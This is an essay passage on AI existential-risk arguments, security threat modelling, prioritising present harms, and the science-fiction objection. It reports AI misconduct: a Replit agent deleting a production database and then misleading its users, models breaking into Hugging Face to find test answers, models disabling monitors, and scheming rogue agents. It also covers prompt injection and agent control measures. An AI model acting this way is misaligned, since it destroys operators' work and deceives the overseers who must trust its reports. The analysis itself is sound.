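Waiting for an incident before adding a control is often sensible. When the email assistant in the earlier example sends its first file to the wrong person, the company loses about $3,000 and learns where it needs a control. But if the first incident is a catastrophe, people learn this only after catastrophic harm is done, and if it kills everybody, no one is left to add the control.

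New kinds of system make this worse. In Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber asks about a system so novel that its builders would have to invent their own best practices, and Coral calls that "serious business". By contrast, the builder of a simple internet-connected product can reuse software that others have checked and look up security practices that were developed because earlier products failed.

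A reader who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy made a good objection in a comment on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. He wrote that large, successful companies often have fairly dysfunctional defences against fraud, but survive because fraud is a tiny fraction of their costs. They would go out of business if it grew a hundredfold, but that is unlikely. If every hole that worries a security expert were fatal, the world's financial system would be about to collapse.

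He is right about most businesses, which can live with known weaknesses because something limits the loss. Banks, for example, cap transfers, reverse payments and call the police. People disagree about whether similar limits would hold for AI. Korman, the security entrepreneur, thinks they would because he expects smaller failures to come first.

The usual reply is that a system may behave well only because it has had no opportunity to do otherwise. An accountant who would steal only when nobody was auditing him will pass every audit. On its own, this reply is unfair to the sceptic because it makes good behaviour worthless as evidence. Testers can partly fix this by staging an opportunity, such as leaving fake credentials where the agent will find them. If the agent leaves them alone, that counts in its favour, provided it could not tell it was being tested.

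### "But how exactly?"

A sceptic will naturally ask how AI could defeat humanity. Yudkowsky has long answered with an analogy to chess. An amateur playing a grandmaster can predict that he will lose, even though he can't predict the grandmaster's moves. If he could predict them, he would play just as well as the grandmaster.

The chess rating system puts a number on this. A player whose opponent is rated *D* points higher should expect, on average, this share of the available points:

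expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

An amateur rated 1500 playing a grandmaster rated 2500 has an expected score of about 0.003 per game, or roughly one point from every 317 games. The calculation uses the 1,000-point rating gap and no information about openings or tactics.

Predicting a defeat without describing it isn't evasive. Coxon could have made this point in September 2026, but only admitted that specific scenarios were hard to convey. However, forecasting a chess result relies on evidence that nobody has about AI. Ratings summarise thousands of past games, and people have never had comparable contests with a system more capable than themselves. Chess players also start with equal pieces, whereas an AI system would start with whatever access people had given it. A grandmaster who gave up his queen and both rooks would lose to a decent club player. Insider controls reduce an AI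 system's advantage in a similar way, by limiting its access from the start.

The argument also assumes a conflict between people and a far stronger system, and is only about who would win. Anyone using it still has to give reasons to expect the conflict, as Bostrom tried to do by arguing that almost any goal gives a system a motive to gather resources.

### Attempts to say how

Coxon told his readers that he needed to "work on" explaining how AI would end humanity. He could draw on LessWrong's page on AI threat models, which lists dozens of attempts, from Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like" in 2019 to "A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI" in March 2026. But any detailed story is open to Schneier's complaint about movie plots.

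A threat model can describe kinds of disaster rather than individual stories. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies and illustrates events in which AI leads to the death of all or nearly all people. Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman present these futures as avoidable and hope that discussing them publicly will build support for prevention. A category can deserve preparation even if no single story in it does. If a hundred mutually exclusive stories each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the chance that one of them happens is 1%. The calculation helps only if the stories share a weakness that a single defence could fix. It also fails if a writer fills the category with impossible stories.

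The philosopher Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, takes a different route and does without a hostile machine. He assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that nobody builds an insatiable agent like the paperclip maximiser. He then makes three claims. AI will cause several distinct harms. Those harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone:

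harm of all together ≫ harm of the first alone + harm of the second alone + …

And the total will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

The harms he describes are mostly familiar, including cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, the spread of biological weapons, accidents and unemployment. He cites the WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service, which cost £92 million, to give a sense of scale. Two such harms might also interact. Suppose an attack shuts down hospital computers during an epidemic while patients receive forged messages saying that the vaccine is poisoned. Either problem would be manageable on its own, but together they are harder to handle because the people who should be correcting the rumours are busy restoring the computers.

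Bales gives sceptics much more to examine than a takeover story does, because they can assess each harm separately and ask how strongly it would affect the others. He compares his work to NASA's studies of how a mission might fail, and claims only that the polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve more thought. NASA, however, has drawings of the spacecraft and test results for its parts. Bales also deliberately leaves out the ways AI might help, such as stronger cyber defences, because he is interested in the worst cases. That is reasonable in a search for failures, but it leaves readers unable to say how likely the catastrophe is. The step from several serious harms to the permanent loss of humanity's potential is the largest of the three, and evidence for the first two claims does little to support it.

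### An adversary without limits

In a 2026 keynote, James Mickens called for hardware to isolate frontier models. But in *This World of Ours*, a humorous column from 2014, he made fun of security researchers who plan for unbeatable enemies. He divided adversaries into the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and everybody else. He wrote that a good password and some suspicion of strange emails are probably enough against everybody else, but that nothing works against the Mossad, because its agents would swap your phone for a piece of uranium shaped like a phone.

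Some talk of superintelligence is open to a serious objection. Whenever someone proposes a control, someone else replies that a sufficiently intelligent system would get around it. That might be true, but it applies equally to every control, and a threat model in which the adversary always wins is no help in choosing between better logging and better locks.

Defenders can answer by setting limits on the adversary and checking them. Yudkowsky's own dialogue shows how, when Coral asks Amber why she believes an attacker will fail to guess a password. "Because it's too hard" won't do. Coral wants two statements of fact: every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which means roughly 2⁵⁰ equally likely possibilities, and no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses. She then breaks down the second. The system rejects guesses less than a second apart, the attacker keeps going for less than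 a month, and he uses fewer than 300,000 connections at once. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so:

2.6 million × 300,000 ≈ 780 billion guesses

That is fewer than a trillion guesses, and even a trillion would give the attacker only about a 1 in 1,100 chance of finding a given password. If someone shows that an attacker could use ten million connections, the team knows which assumption was wrong.

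An AI team could write down its limits in the same form. It might state that the model cannot find an unknown flaw in the software that confines it, that it can reach only certain machines, and that staff will see an alert within ten minutes. Testers can try to disprove each of these. The limits would need frequent revision, because a new model may do what the last one could not, and better prompting may later reveal an ability that a test missed. Measurement therefore answers Mickens only for systems that already exist.

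A reader's comment beneath Schneier's *Mickens on Security* (2015) hints at this case: if an enemy like the Mossad will get through whatever you do, it is probably wise not to make that enemy. Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion about AI. In his dialogue, Amber protests that it is unreasonable to worry about a system acquiring "cosmic powers" in a millisecond. Coral replies that if the system would hurt you once it had that power, it is already, in some sense, trying to hurt you and failing only because it is too weak, so you should design a different one. Imagining an adversary without limits doesn't help you choose between defences, but it can help you decide whether to build the system at all. Many arguments about AI doom go wrong because one person is discussing which defences to use and the other is discussing whether to build the system.

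### Whether there is an adversary at all

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejected the comparison with computer security in a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky. He argued that machine learning is a different kind of field and isn't an adversarial contest. A security engineer faces people searching for a hole, but training involves no such adversary. Developers adjust the network until it does what they reward, and an intelligent opponent appears only if training produces one, which is the point in dispute. Trained networks also tolerate damage better than ordinary programs. Engineers can often delete a good share of a network's connections without breaking it, whereas a program with random lines missing usually crashes.

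Yudkowsky anticipated some of this in 2017, when he treated optimisation as a more important source of risk than an adversary. Training rewards whatever scores well, so if a loophole scores better than honest work, training will tend to favour the loophole even when nobody is attacking. In 2026, models looking for the answers to their own test broke into Hugging Face, a route no one had told them to find, which suggests that the worry is reasonable.

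Pope still has the stronger argument on one point. The existence of software bugs doesn't show that a search that finds loopholes in a test will become a search for ways to escape human control. Supporters of the security mindset need separate evidence about which goals training produces and how strongly systems pursue them. If that evidence showed that trained systems reliably shared their developers' aims, the insider analogy would be much weaker.

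A threat model limited to human adversaries would still cover some AI threats, because agents in use have such adversaries, for example a stranger who sends a hostile message to an AI email assistant. If the assistant leaks a company's mailbox, it matters little to the company whether the hostile goal came from training or from the message.

### What practitioners now plan for

Security organisations have already accepted one part of this case, that a failure can be listed before it has happened. In April 2025, Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, published a list of ways that agents can fail. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes that first version as "largely forward-looking", based on interviews, threat modelling with other companies and some early experience. The team revised the list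 after a year of testing.

OWASP, a nonprofit whose rankings of software weaknesses many companies use as a checklist, published its first top ten for AI agents in December 2025. In Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, three leaders of the project describe the tenth entry, "Rogue Agents", as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" and say that the risks on the list are not theoretical. The slides in Sotiropoulos (2026), *Agentic Security*, define rogue agents as compromised or malicious agents that depart from their intended goals, collude, copy themselves or hijack workflows, "acting as autonomous insider threats". The advice is to treat an agent's odd behaviour like an insider's.

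The slides give the example of an agent on Replit, a coding platform. It invented a maintenance task for itself, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting what it had done. Sotiropoulos puts the word "deceptive" in quotation marks and adds that this is "not a Terminator Movie". He applies the insider model without claiming that the agent meant harm.

Summaries of OWASP's entry on rogue agents disagree about how an agent goes rogue. *Rogue agents*, from the security company Snyk, refers to "malicious or compromised" agents, which might suggest that an outsider is always to blame. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes them as "compromised or misaligned". *OWASP ASI10*, a glossary from another vendor, PointGuard AI, goes furthest and includes "scheming", in which an agent appears to comply while it pursues a hidden objective.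 AI safety researchers have used that word for years, and it now appears in material that vendors write for corporate security teams.

Governments have moved in the same direction. On 1 May 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents with the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. As quoted by the technology company TinyFish, the agencies tell organisations to "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" until security practices and testing mature. They also tell organisations to prioritise containment and reversible actions over efficiency. Digital Watch's *Joint cybersecurity agencies publish guidance on secure adoption of agentic AI* notes that the guidance covers risks from the agents' own behaviour as well as threats to the agents.

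Microsoft gives its customers similar advice. Its *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* concedes that the company cannot anticipate every "emergent behavior" and recommends designs that make failures less likely or less damaging. Yudkowsky would probably regard most of these measures as ordinary paranoia, defences around a system that nobody fully understands. The agencies and vendors don't claim otherwise. They have no equivalent of the hashed password, so they limit what a failure can affect.

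Rogue agents are still a small part of the work. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* covers the larger part, which involves a human attacker. The rogue agent in OWASP's example destroyed a database, and the joint guidance is for organisations that build or run agents on their own networks. A security team can now reasonably include a misaligned agent in its threat model. But if it listed a million deaths as the potential loss, it would still have to explain how the agent could go from destroying a database to causing those deaths, and which of the controls along the way the team was responsible for.

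## The case for putting present harms first

A security team can agree that a misaligned agent belongs in its threat model and still have to decide when to work on it. Suppose a hospital's scheduling software keeps giving the worst appointments to patients who speak little English. That harm is happening now, and the engineers who could fix it are the same ones who would prepare for an agent that might one day escape its controls.

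People who want to prioritize present harms can accept that AI may eventually cause a catastrophe, because their claim is about which problems to work on first. That claim needs weaker premises than the claim that catastrophe is science fiction, and showing that a catastrophe is possible isn't enough to refute it.

### Important and urgent

On 30 May 2023, the day the Center for AI Safety released its sentence about extinction, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied with *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. The world was still in a pandemic, the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and catastrophic climate change had very likely begun. They asked whether extinction by AI was equally pressing.

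The critics then argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. The critics suspected that most signatories instead thought runaway AI was some way off and depended on a scientific advance nobody could foresee. In that case, they argued, the harms AI was already causing deserved more weight, and people could start on them without waiting for the advance. They also doubted that a society that neglected present AI risks would cope with later ones.

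Lazar and colleagues thought that a reckless or malicious person using AI could probably do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much earlier. They also distrusted the rules that industry leaders proposed for future systems, because those rules would strengthen the leaders' own companies. They still endorsed precaution, and wanted extreme risks to be part of the conversation without dominating it. Schneier ranked the risks the same way, and so did Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) two years later, which added that researchers had fewer resources by then.

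The argument depends heavily on when it is made. In 2023 one could reasonably say that most signatories thought runaway AI was distant. By September 2026 Amodei, one of the signatories, was warning of internet-wide agent swarms within a year. If he believes that, the first half of the dilemma applies to him, and he owes the public an explanation of why his company is still building AI. If he is wrong about the timing, the second half is about as strong as it was in 2023.

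The dispute over priority is largely a dispute over forecasts. For *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview show about technology. They compared thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. The two sides mostly disagreed about what would happen and what would cause it, such as how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from a failure, and rarely about current facts. Podcast guests are a narrow sample, but if the pattern holds more widely, listing more present harms won't persuade people who disagree about what will happen in the next five years.

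Urgency also depends on more than the date of the harm:

latest time to start = expected date of harm − time needed to prepare

A harm that is further off isn't necessarily less urgent, since preventing it may take years. If a town expects a great flood in ten years and needs eight years to build a wall, it has to start within two, even if a burst pipe is flooding the shops today and should be fixed first. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to people who dismiss existential risk, cites a similar point from Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, that decisions made about a technology now may heavily constrain the decisions available later. Lazar and colleagues could accept this, since they wanted institutions able to take on new risks.

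### Observable and speculative risks

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) of the University of Tunis turns the priority argument into a ranking. He divides AI risks into an observable level and a speculative level, then rates each risk on criteria that include the evidence for it and its *tractability*, meaning how much anyone can do about it. The manuscript was under review when he released it in November 2025.

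| Risk | Level | Evidence | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour displacement | Observable | Documented | High |
| Amplified bias | Observable | Measured | Medium |
| Concentration of power | Observable | Quantified | Low |
| Misaligned superintelligence | Speculative | Hypothetical | Near zero |
| Recursive self-improvement | Speculative | Unobserved | Currently intractable |

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system redesigns itself, and each improved version does the same, without people directing it. El Louadi writes that the speculative level has "zero empirical validation" and wants governments to turn to the observable level. He quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, who said in Lisbon that AI was already killing people through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and concentrated power.

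Ranking by evidence is sensible, but much of the labour displacement he classes as observable is a forecast by the standard he applies to superintelligence. His figure of "300M+ jobs at risk" is an estimate of how many jobs AI might affect, not a count of jobs lost. He also considers concentrated power the real danger but rates its tractability as low, so anyone who put present harms first because people can fix them would have to rank it lower.

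El Louadi's two graphs don't show what he wants them to show. The first is meant to show that AI progress has been smooth, with no sudden bend that would suggest self-improvement. But he calculated the line by putting the growth of computing power into a formula that gives smooth results, so it would look smooth however the models had actually progressed. The second shows yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose. But gains have to shrink as scores approach the maximum of 100%. He has better, more direct evidence in his observation that human researchers, not models, devised every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025.

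Whether El Louadi's "zero" is still correct after the events of 2026 depends on what he is counting. Nobody has observed a misaligned superintelligence, because nobody has built a superintelligence. But the OpenAI models that broke into a real company, Hugging Face, to find the answers to a test were capable systems pursuing the wrong goal. El Louadi could reply that he had already listed ordinary alignment difficulties as observable and highly tractable. That is a fair reading of his scheme, but the scheme is flawed because each link in the chain moves to the observable level as soon as somebody sees it, so the speculative level stays at zero however many links people have seen.

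The row on self-improvement has a similar fault, because it treats self-improvement as either present or absent. A company might let its models do a tenth of the research on their successors, then a third, then most of it. None of those stages would count as sustained, autonomous self-improvement, but a regulator would want to know which one the company had reached. El Louadi's statement that no leading model had devised and deployed a new type of design was a claim about November 2025, and someone has to check it again for every new generation of models.

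El Louadi's ranking has only two levels, which is too few for this purpose. If a model disabled its monitor in a laboratory test, that would be a demonstrated threat, but it would have no obvious place in the ranking.

### Ranking flaws by whether anyone exploits them

Computer security has a more developed way of ranking by evidence, which it adopted because no company can fix every flaw. Researchers and vendors give each publicly known software flaw a number in a shared list called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). By the end of 2025 the list had more than 300,000 entries, including about 48,000 added that year, but attackers never exploit most of the flaws listed.

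CISA keeps a much shorter catalogue of *known exploited vulnerabilities*. To be listed, a flaw must have a CVE number, reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it in a real attack, and a clear way to deal with it, such as an update from the vendor. A published proof of concept doesn't count as exploitation. When CISA launched the catalogue in November 2021, it ordered civilian federal agencies to fix the listed flaws by set deadlines. Many private companies now use the catalogue too. At the end of 2025 it contained just under 1,500 flaws, or roughly one in 200 of those published.

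The *Exploit Prediction Scoring System*, or EPSS, estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that someone will try to exploit a software flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes a daily score for each CVE entry. A statistical model produces the score by comparing the flaw with thousands of earlier ones, using information such as who makes the software, how old the flaw is and whether attack code is publicly available. Attacks that sensors later detect on real networks become training data for the model.

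In 2024 the Cyentia Institute, a research firm that works with FIRST on EPSS, estimated that attackers had exploited about 6% of all published vulnerabilities. That is more than ten times the share in CISA's catalogue. The counts differ because Cyentia's estimate includes any attempt that sensors recognise, whereas CISA requires reliable evidence and an available remedy. By either count, a company that fixed the most alarming-sounding flaws first would waste most of its effort.

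An example with invented numbers shows what ranking gains. A company has 2,000 unrepaired flaws and time to fix 200 this month. Attackers will try 40 of the 2,000. If the company chooses at random, it will fix about 4 of those 40. Suppose that a good ranking lets it fix 30. The designers of EPSS judge such a strategy by two measures:

coverage = exploited flaws fixed ÷ all exploited flaws = 30 ÷ 40 = 75%

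efficiency = exploited flaws fixed ÷ all flaws fixed = 30 ÷ 200 = 15%

This is the practical case for putting present harms first. The company has stopped many more attacks for the same amount of work, without having to dismiss the other 1,800 flaws as science fiction. But even a team that ranks strictly by evidence spends most of its time on threats that don't occur. Here, 170 of the 200 repairs were for attacks that never came, and the security manager would still be pleased with the result.

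Neither tool can be used to predict the first attack of its kind. A flaw that nobody has reported has no CVE number, so it has no EPSS score and can't appear in CISA's catalogue, even if a spy agency is using it today. CISA lists a flaw only after attackers have used it against at least one victim. EPSS can score a flaw that nobody has exploited yet, but only because it resembles flaws with a history. An AI system that resists shutdown has no CVE number, and there aren't thousands of similar cases to compare it with. EPSS also estimates only the likelihood of an attack, not the damage, and FIRST tells users to combine it with other information. Most security teams already know not to treat a missing score as a low one.

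### What attackers actually do

Real attackers are often lazy, which gives security people another reason to distrust clever threats. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, a 2022 paper by Giovanni Apruzzese and five colleagues from universities and industry, makes this case about attacks on machine learning. Academics in that field had spent years on *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. In the classic method, the attacker computes a gradient, which shows how much a tiny change to each part of the input would shift the model's answer, and then makes the changes that shift it most. Invisible changes to the pixels can make a model label a picture of a panda as a gibbon.

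The paper looked at what criminals did instead. It examined phishing pages that had caused trouble for a commercial detector, a system trained to recognise fake login pages by their appearance. The criminals had used tricks like blurring or cropping a company's logo, which took no mathematics and worked well enough. The paper concluded that abundant evidence suggested attackers use simple methods, and that practitioners had therefore not made the academic defences a priority. It recommended that researchers build threat models around what an attack costs and what the attacker gains.

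This argument is strong for AI misuse. A fraudster who can clone a voice with a cheap app has no reason to build anything more sophisticated, and a company that prepares for sophisticated attacks while its staff still follow instructions from cloned voices has its priorities wrong. The paper also corrects a habit in research of treating a demonstrated attack as an imminent one, when criminals may not use it for years because they have something easier.

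The argument applies less well to misaligned AI. Criminals avoid computing gradients because it takes time and they don't need the result. But training a neural network consists largely of computing gradients, so training may find a loophole in the scoring without extra effort from anyone. The effort an attack requires can also change quickly. An attack that took a skilled team a month in 2022 might take an AI agent an afternoon, and threat models based on attackers' effort would then have to change too. Apruzzese and his colleagues would presumably agree, since their argument was about how much effort attacks take.

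### The "if" that disappears

The philosophical version of the case is older than the current argument about AI. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised how ethicists discussed nanotechnology and human enhancement. They would begin with a conditional about a remote technology, such as "if people could stop ageing, we would have to decide who gets the treatment", and by the end of the sentence they were treating the technology as something society must prepare for now. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional". In his most extreme example, anyone who doubts that research can deliver immortality becomes complicit in murder.

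The step he objects to is invalid as it stands:

If *A* happens, we will have to deal with *B*. Therefore we have to deal with *B* now.

The conclusion needs another premise, that *A* is likely enough to matter and that waiting to find out would be too late. Nordmann thinks people often support this premise by extending a trend. His example is a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell words by concentrating. The devices' speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute in 2006. The workshop's draft minutes suggested that if progress continued at that rate, patients might communicate at the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that there was no trend to extend, because selecting letters was not an early stage of transmitting thoughts.

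He also argues that ethical concern is a scarce resource, which people should not squander on incredible futures while present technologies are changing the world. He contrasts such speculation with the response to global warming. The public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, then asked about its present causes and looked for ways to slow it, rather than calling for an ethics of life under water.

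That contrast is a useful test for AI warnings. A researcher who measures how often models disable their monitors, and studies what in their training causes it, is working like a climate scientist. Debating which laws a superintelligence should follow is more like writing the ethics of life under water, unless the debate also explains why a superintelligence would arrive.

Nordmann's judgement of what was incredible has aged badly in one respect. Nick Bostrom had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI was "making a big assumption" that could well be false. Nordmann objected that Bostrom was treating a lack of certainty as a reason to take the possibility seriously. In 2026 some of the world's richest companies say they are trying to build such AI. They may fail, but Bostrom's advice to consider the possibility now looks sensible.

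The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that a rule against speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and exclude some of the most important work in ethics. She considered the focus on speculation a distraction, and thought ethicists should concentrate on whatever protects or produces the most value, whether the problem is current or distant. If an outcome is bad enough, an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits can favour preparing for it even when it is unlikely.

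Roache is right that a threat's remoteness doesn't settle how much attention it deserves. But her standard requires people to compare values they often can't estimate, and her reply doesn't answer Nordmann's complaint about the missing premise. Someone who wants work on a future AI threat to start today still has to state the "if", give reasons for believing it, and explain why the work can't wait.

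Price defends a lower standard, arguing that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He cites the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests that even the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, would be a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

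Price's principle is a good reply to *Nature*'s 2023 editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It is a weaker reply to Lazar and colleagues, who never proposed ignoring the risk, because a low bar for taking a threat seriously doesn't determine how much priority it deserves. Price responds by asking why people shouldn't work on both present harms and catastrophic risks, especially as the same regulators will have to deal with both. Some measures do address both, although he accepts that time and money are limited.

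### Whether doom crowds out the present

The argument for putting present harms first is much stronger if talk of catastrophe draws attention away from them, as many critics say it does. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Lajoie, Sridhar and two colleagues, argues that this happens because people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it.

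That could be true without AI's present harms losing any attention. People who think about extinction might give less attention to sport or tax policy instead, and someone alarmed about rogue AI might go on to read about biased hiring software. The distraction claim is empirical, and political scientists have tested part of it.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 3,000 split equally between Britain and the United States, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each treatment group read five news headlines with short opening texts, about either existential threats, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes,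 and in the later experiments also how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

The existential headlines did make people take existential risk more seriously, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't lower the corresponding ratings for immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the smaller increase was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Whichever headlines people had read, they also rated immediate harms higher than existential ones for both capability and likelihood.

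One result points the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the *impact* of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The correction matters because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of them were true, testing each at the 5% level would still produce about three or four false positives on average. The third experiment, with more people, found a small change in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. The drop was probably noise, but the evidence doesn't rule out a small effect.

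The experiments also tested much briefer exposure than the years of headlines and summits that worry critics. Participants read five headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* and answered questions in the same survey. In the ratings behind the main result, they could also give every risk a high score, whereas a minister with one slot in the legislative calendar has to choose. When the University of Zurich announced the results, Hoes stated the finding more cautiously than in her paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

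Findings from campaigners give another reason to doubt the distraction claim. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigns, report that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that public concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They have an interest in finding messages that work, but they were studying how to campaign effectively and did not test for distraction. Still, if extinction doesn't hold the public's attention for long, it probably isn't drawing much attention away from other issues.

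The evidence on money and law is patchier than the evidence on public concern. After warnings about extinction became prominent in spring 2023, some organisations that work on present harms received larger grants than before. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. Nobody knows what these funders would have given without the warnings, and a few grants are little evidence about government research budgets.

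President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 at the height of the extinction debate, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. Britain's AI Safety Summit the following month fits the claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms better. Three of its four round tables on risk were on subjects related to catastrophe, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said they were not playing down the other harms, which they thought existing national and international processes could handle better.

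Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that stories of catastrophic AI are already shaping policy. They point to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning in a speech to the European Parliament in 2023. They also cite the appointment of Yoshua Bengio, a prominent scientist who warns of existential risk, to help lead work on a European code of practice, and SB 1047, a Californian bill that the Center helped to draft, which would have required safety tests for the most advanced models. Oddly, they count the investor Marc Andreessen's closeness to the American vice president as a success for the existential-risk agenda, although they call Andreessen an accelerationist, someone who wants AI to develop faster.

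These examples show that concern about catastrophic risk has had influence, but not that it has displaced action on present harms. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risk, and signed several bills on present harms, including sexual deepfakes and deceptive election material. The state passed a narrower law on catastrophic risk a year later.

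Bareis and colleagues mainly reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk, and their findings support a different criticism, that almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, institutions or politics that any dangerous AI would depend on. They also assert that any resources spent on one future inevitably come from another future or from a present problem. That is true of a fixed budget, but they don't measure whether AI policy has one. Finding out would require following particular budgets, committee hours and regulators' staff over several years to see what shrank when work on catastrophe grew.

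## Whether sounding like fiction counts against a threat

A person who calls a threat "science fiction" may be inferring that it is false because it appears in films, that people believe it too easily because they have seen it in films, or that it is improbable because it sounds absurd. Each inference needs different evidence, and someone can accept one while rejecting the others.

### "It appears in films, so it is false"

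Films also show bank robberies, epidemics and plane crashes, all of which happen. For a film to count against a threat, writers would have to be more likely to film it if it were unreal than if it were real. The relevant ratio resembles the one for judging a laboratory's warnings:

chance of a film if the threat is unreal ÷ chance of a film if the threat is real

Writers choose what is exciting to watch, and a machine uprising is exciting whether or not anyone could build the machine. Such a threat is therefore about as likely to appear in a film if it is impossible as if it is possible, so the film should barely change anybody's estimate. Impossible threats may be slightly more likely to appear, because writers can use things such as time travel. But a sceptic who relies on this has to identify what is impossible about the threat in question, and that would be an objection even if the film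 didn't exist.

The same reasoning rules out films as evidence *for* a threat. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, complains that more than half the time, when he brings up advanced AI, people respond with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They treat these stories as if they were historical cases, even though they don't think they are prophecies. He admits to doing it himself. In a discussion of whether linking brains to computers would make people much cleverer, someone mentioned a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had such a link and didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then realised he was using facts about a fictional character to settle a question about the real world.

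Few sceptics would defend the inference when it is stated this plainly, and most who call a threat science fiction have another argument. In The Contrarian's *The Other AIs*, a critic mocks the laboratories' "Black Mirror future", after the television series, but mainly argues that talk about what AI might do distracts from what its makers are choosing to do now. That argument does not depend on whether the threat resembles fiction.

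### "It appears in films, so we believe it too easily"

In 2023 a US Air Force colonel described a simulation in which an AI drone, trained to destroy missile sites, attacked its operator because the operator kept calling off strikes. News outlets spread the story widely. The next day the Air Force said that he had been describing a hypothetical "thought experiment". The plot was familiar from films about disobedient machines, which probably made the story easier to believe and to print.

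This inference is sounder than the previous one because it concerns the audience's judgement, which psychologists can test. Their best-known result starts from a rule of probability. An event can't be less likely than the same event with something added:

P(*A* and *B*) ≤ P(*B*)

In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often break this rule, an error they called the *conjunction fallacy*. In one experiment they asked some people to estimate the chance that an event would happen in 1983, and asked others about the same event together with a possible cause. They put the first pair of questions below to 245 students in Canada, and the second pair to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts.

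| Event in 1983 | Estimate for the event alone | Added cause | Estimate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend all diplomatic relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |

The figures are geometric means, a kind of average that a few very high answers can't dominate. The forecasters thought a diplomatic break preceded by an invasion was more than three times as likely as a diplomatic break for any reason, including an invasion.

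Adding a motive also makes a story more convincing. Tversky and Kahneman described a meek businessman, once convicted of smuggling and now under police investigation, and asked students to rank the possible conclusions of the investigation by likelihood. The students ranked "he killed one of his employees" below "he killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police", although the first statement allows for any motive, including that one. Similarly, a story about an AI system that kills people becomes more convincing when the narrator explains that the system needed their electricity.

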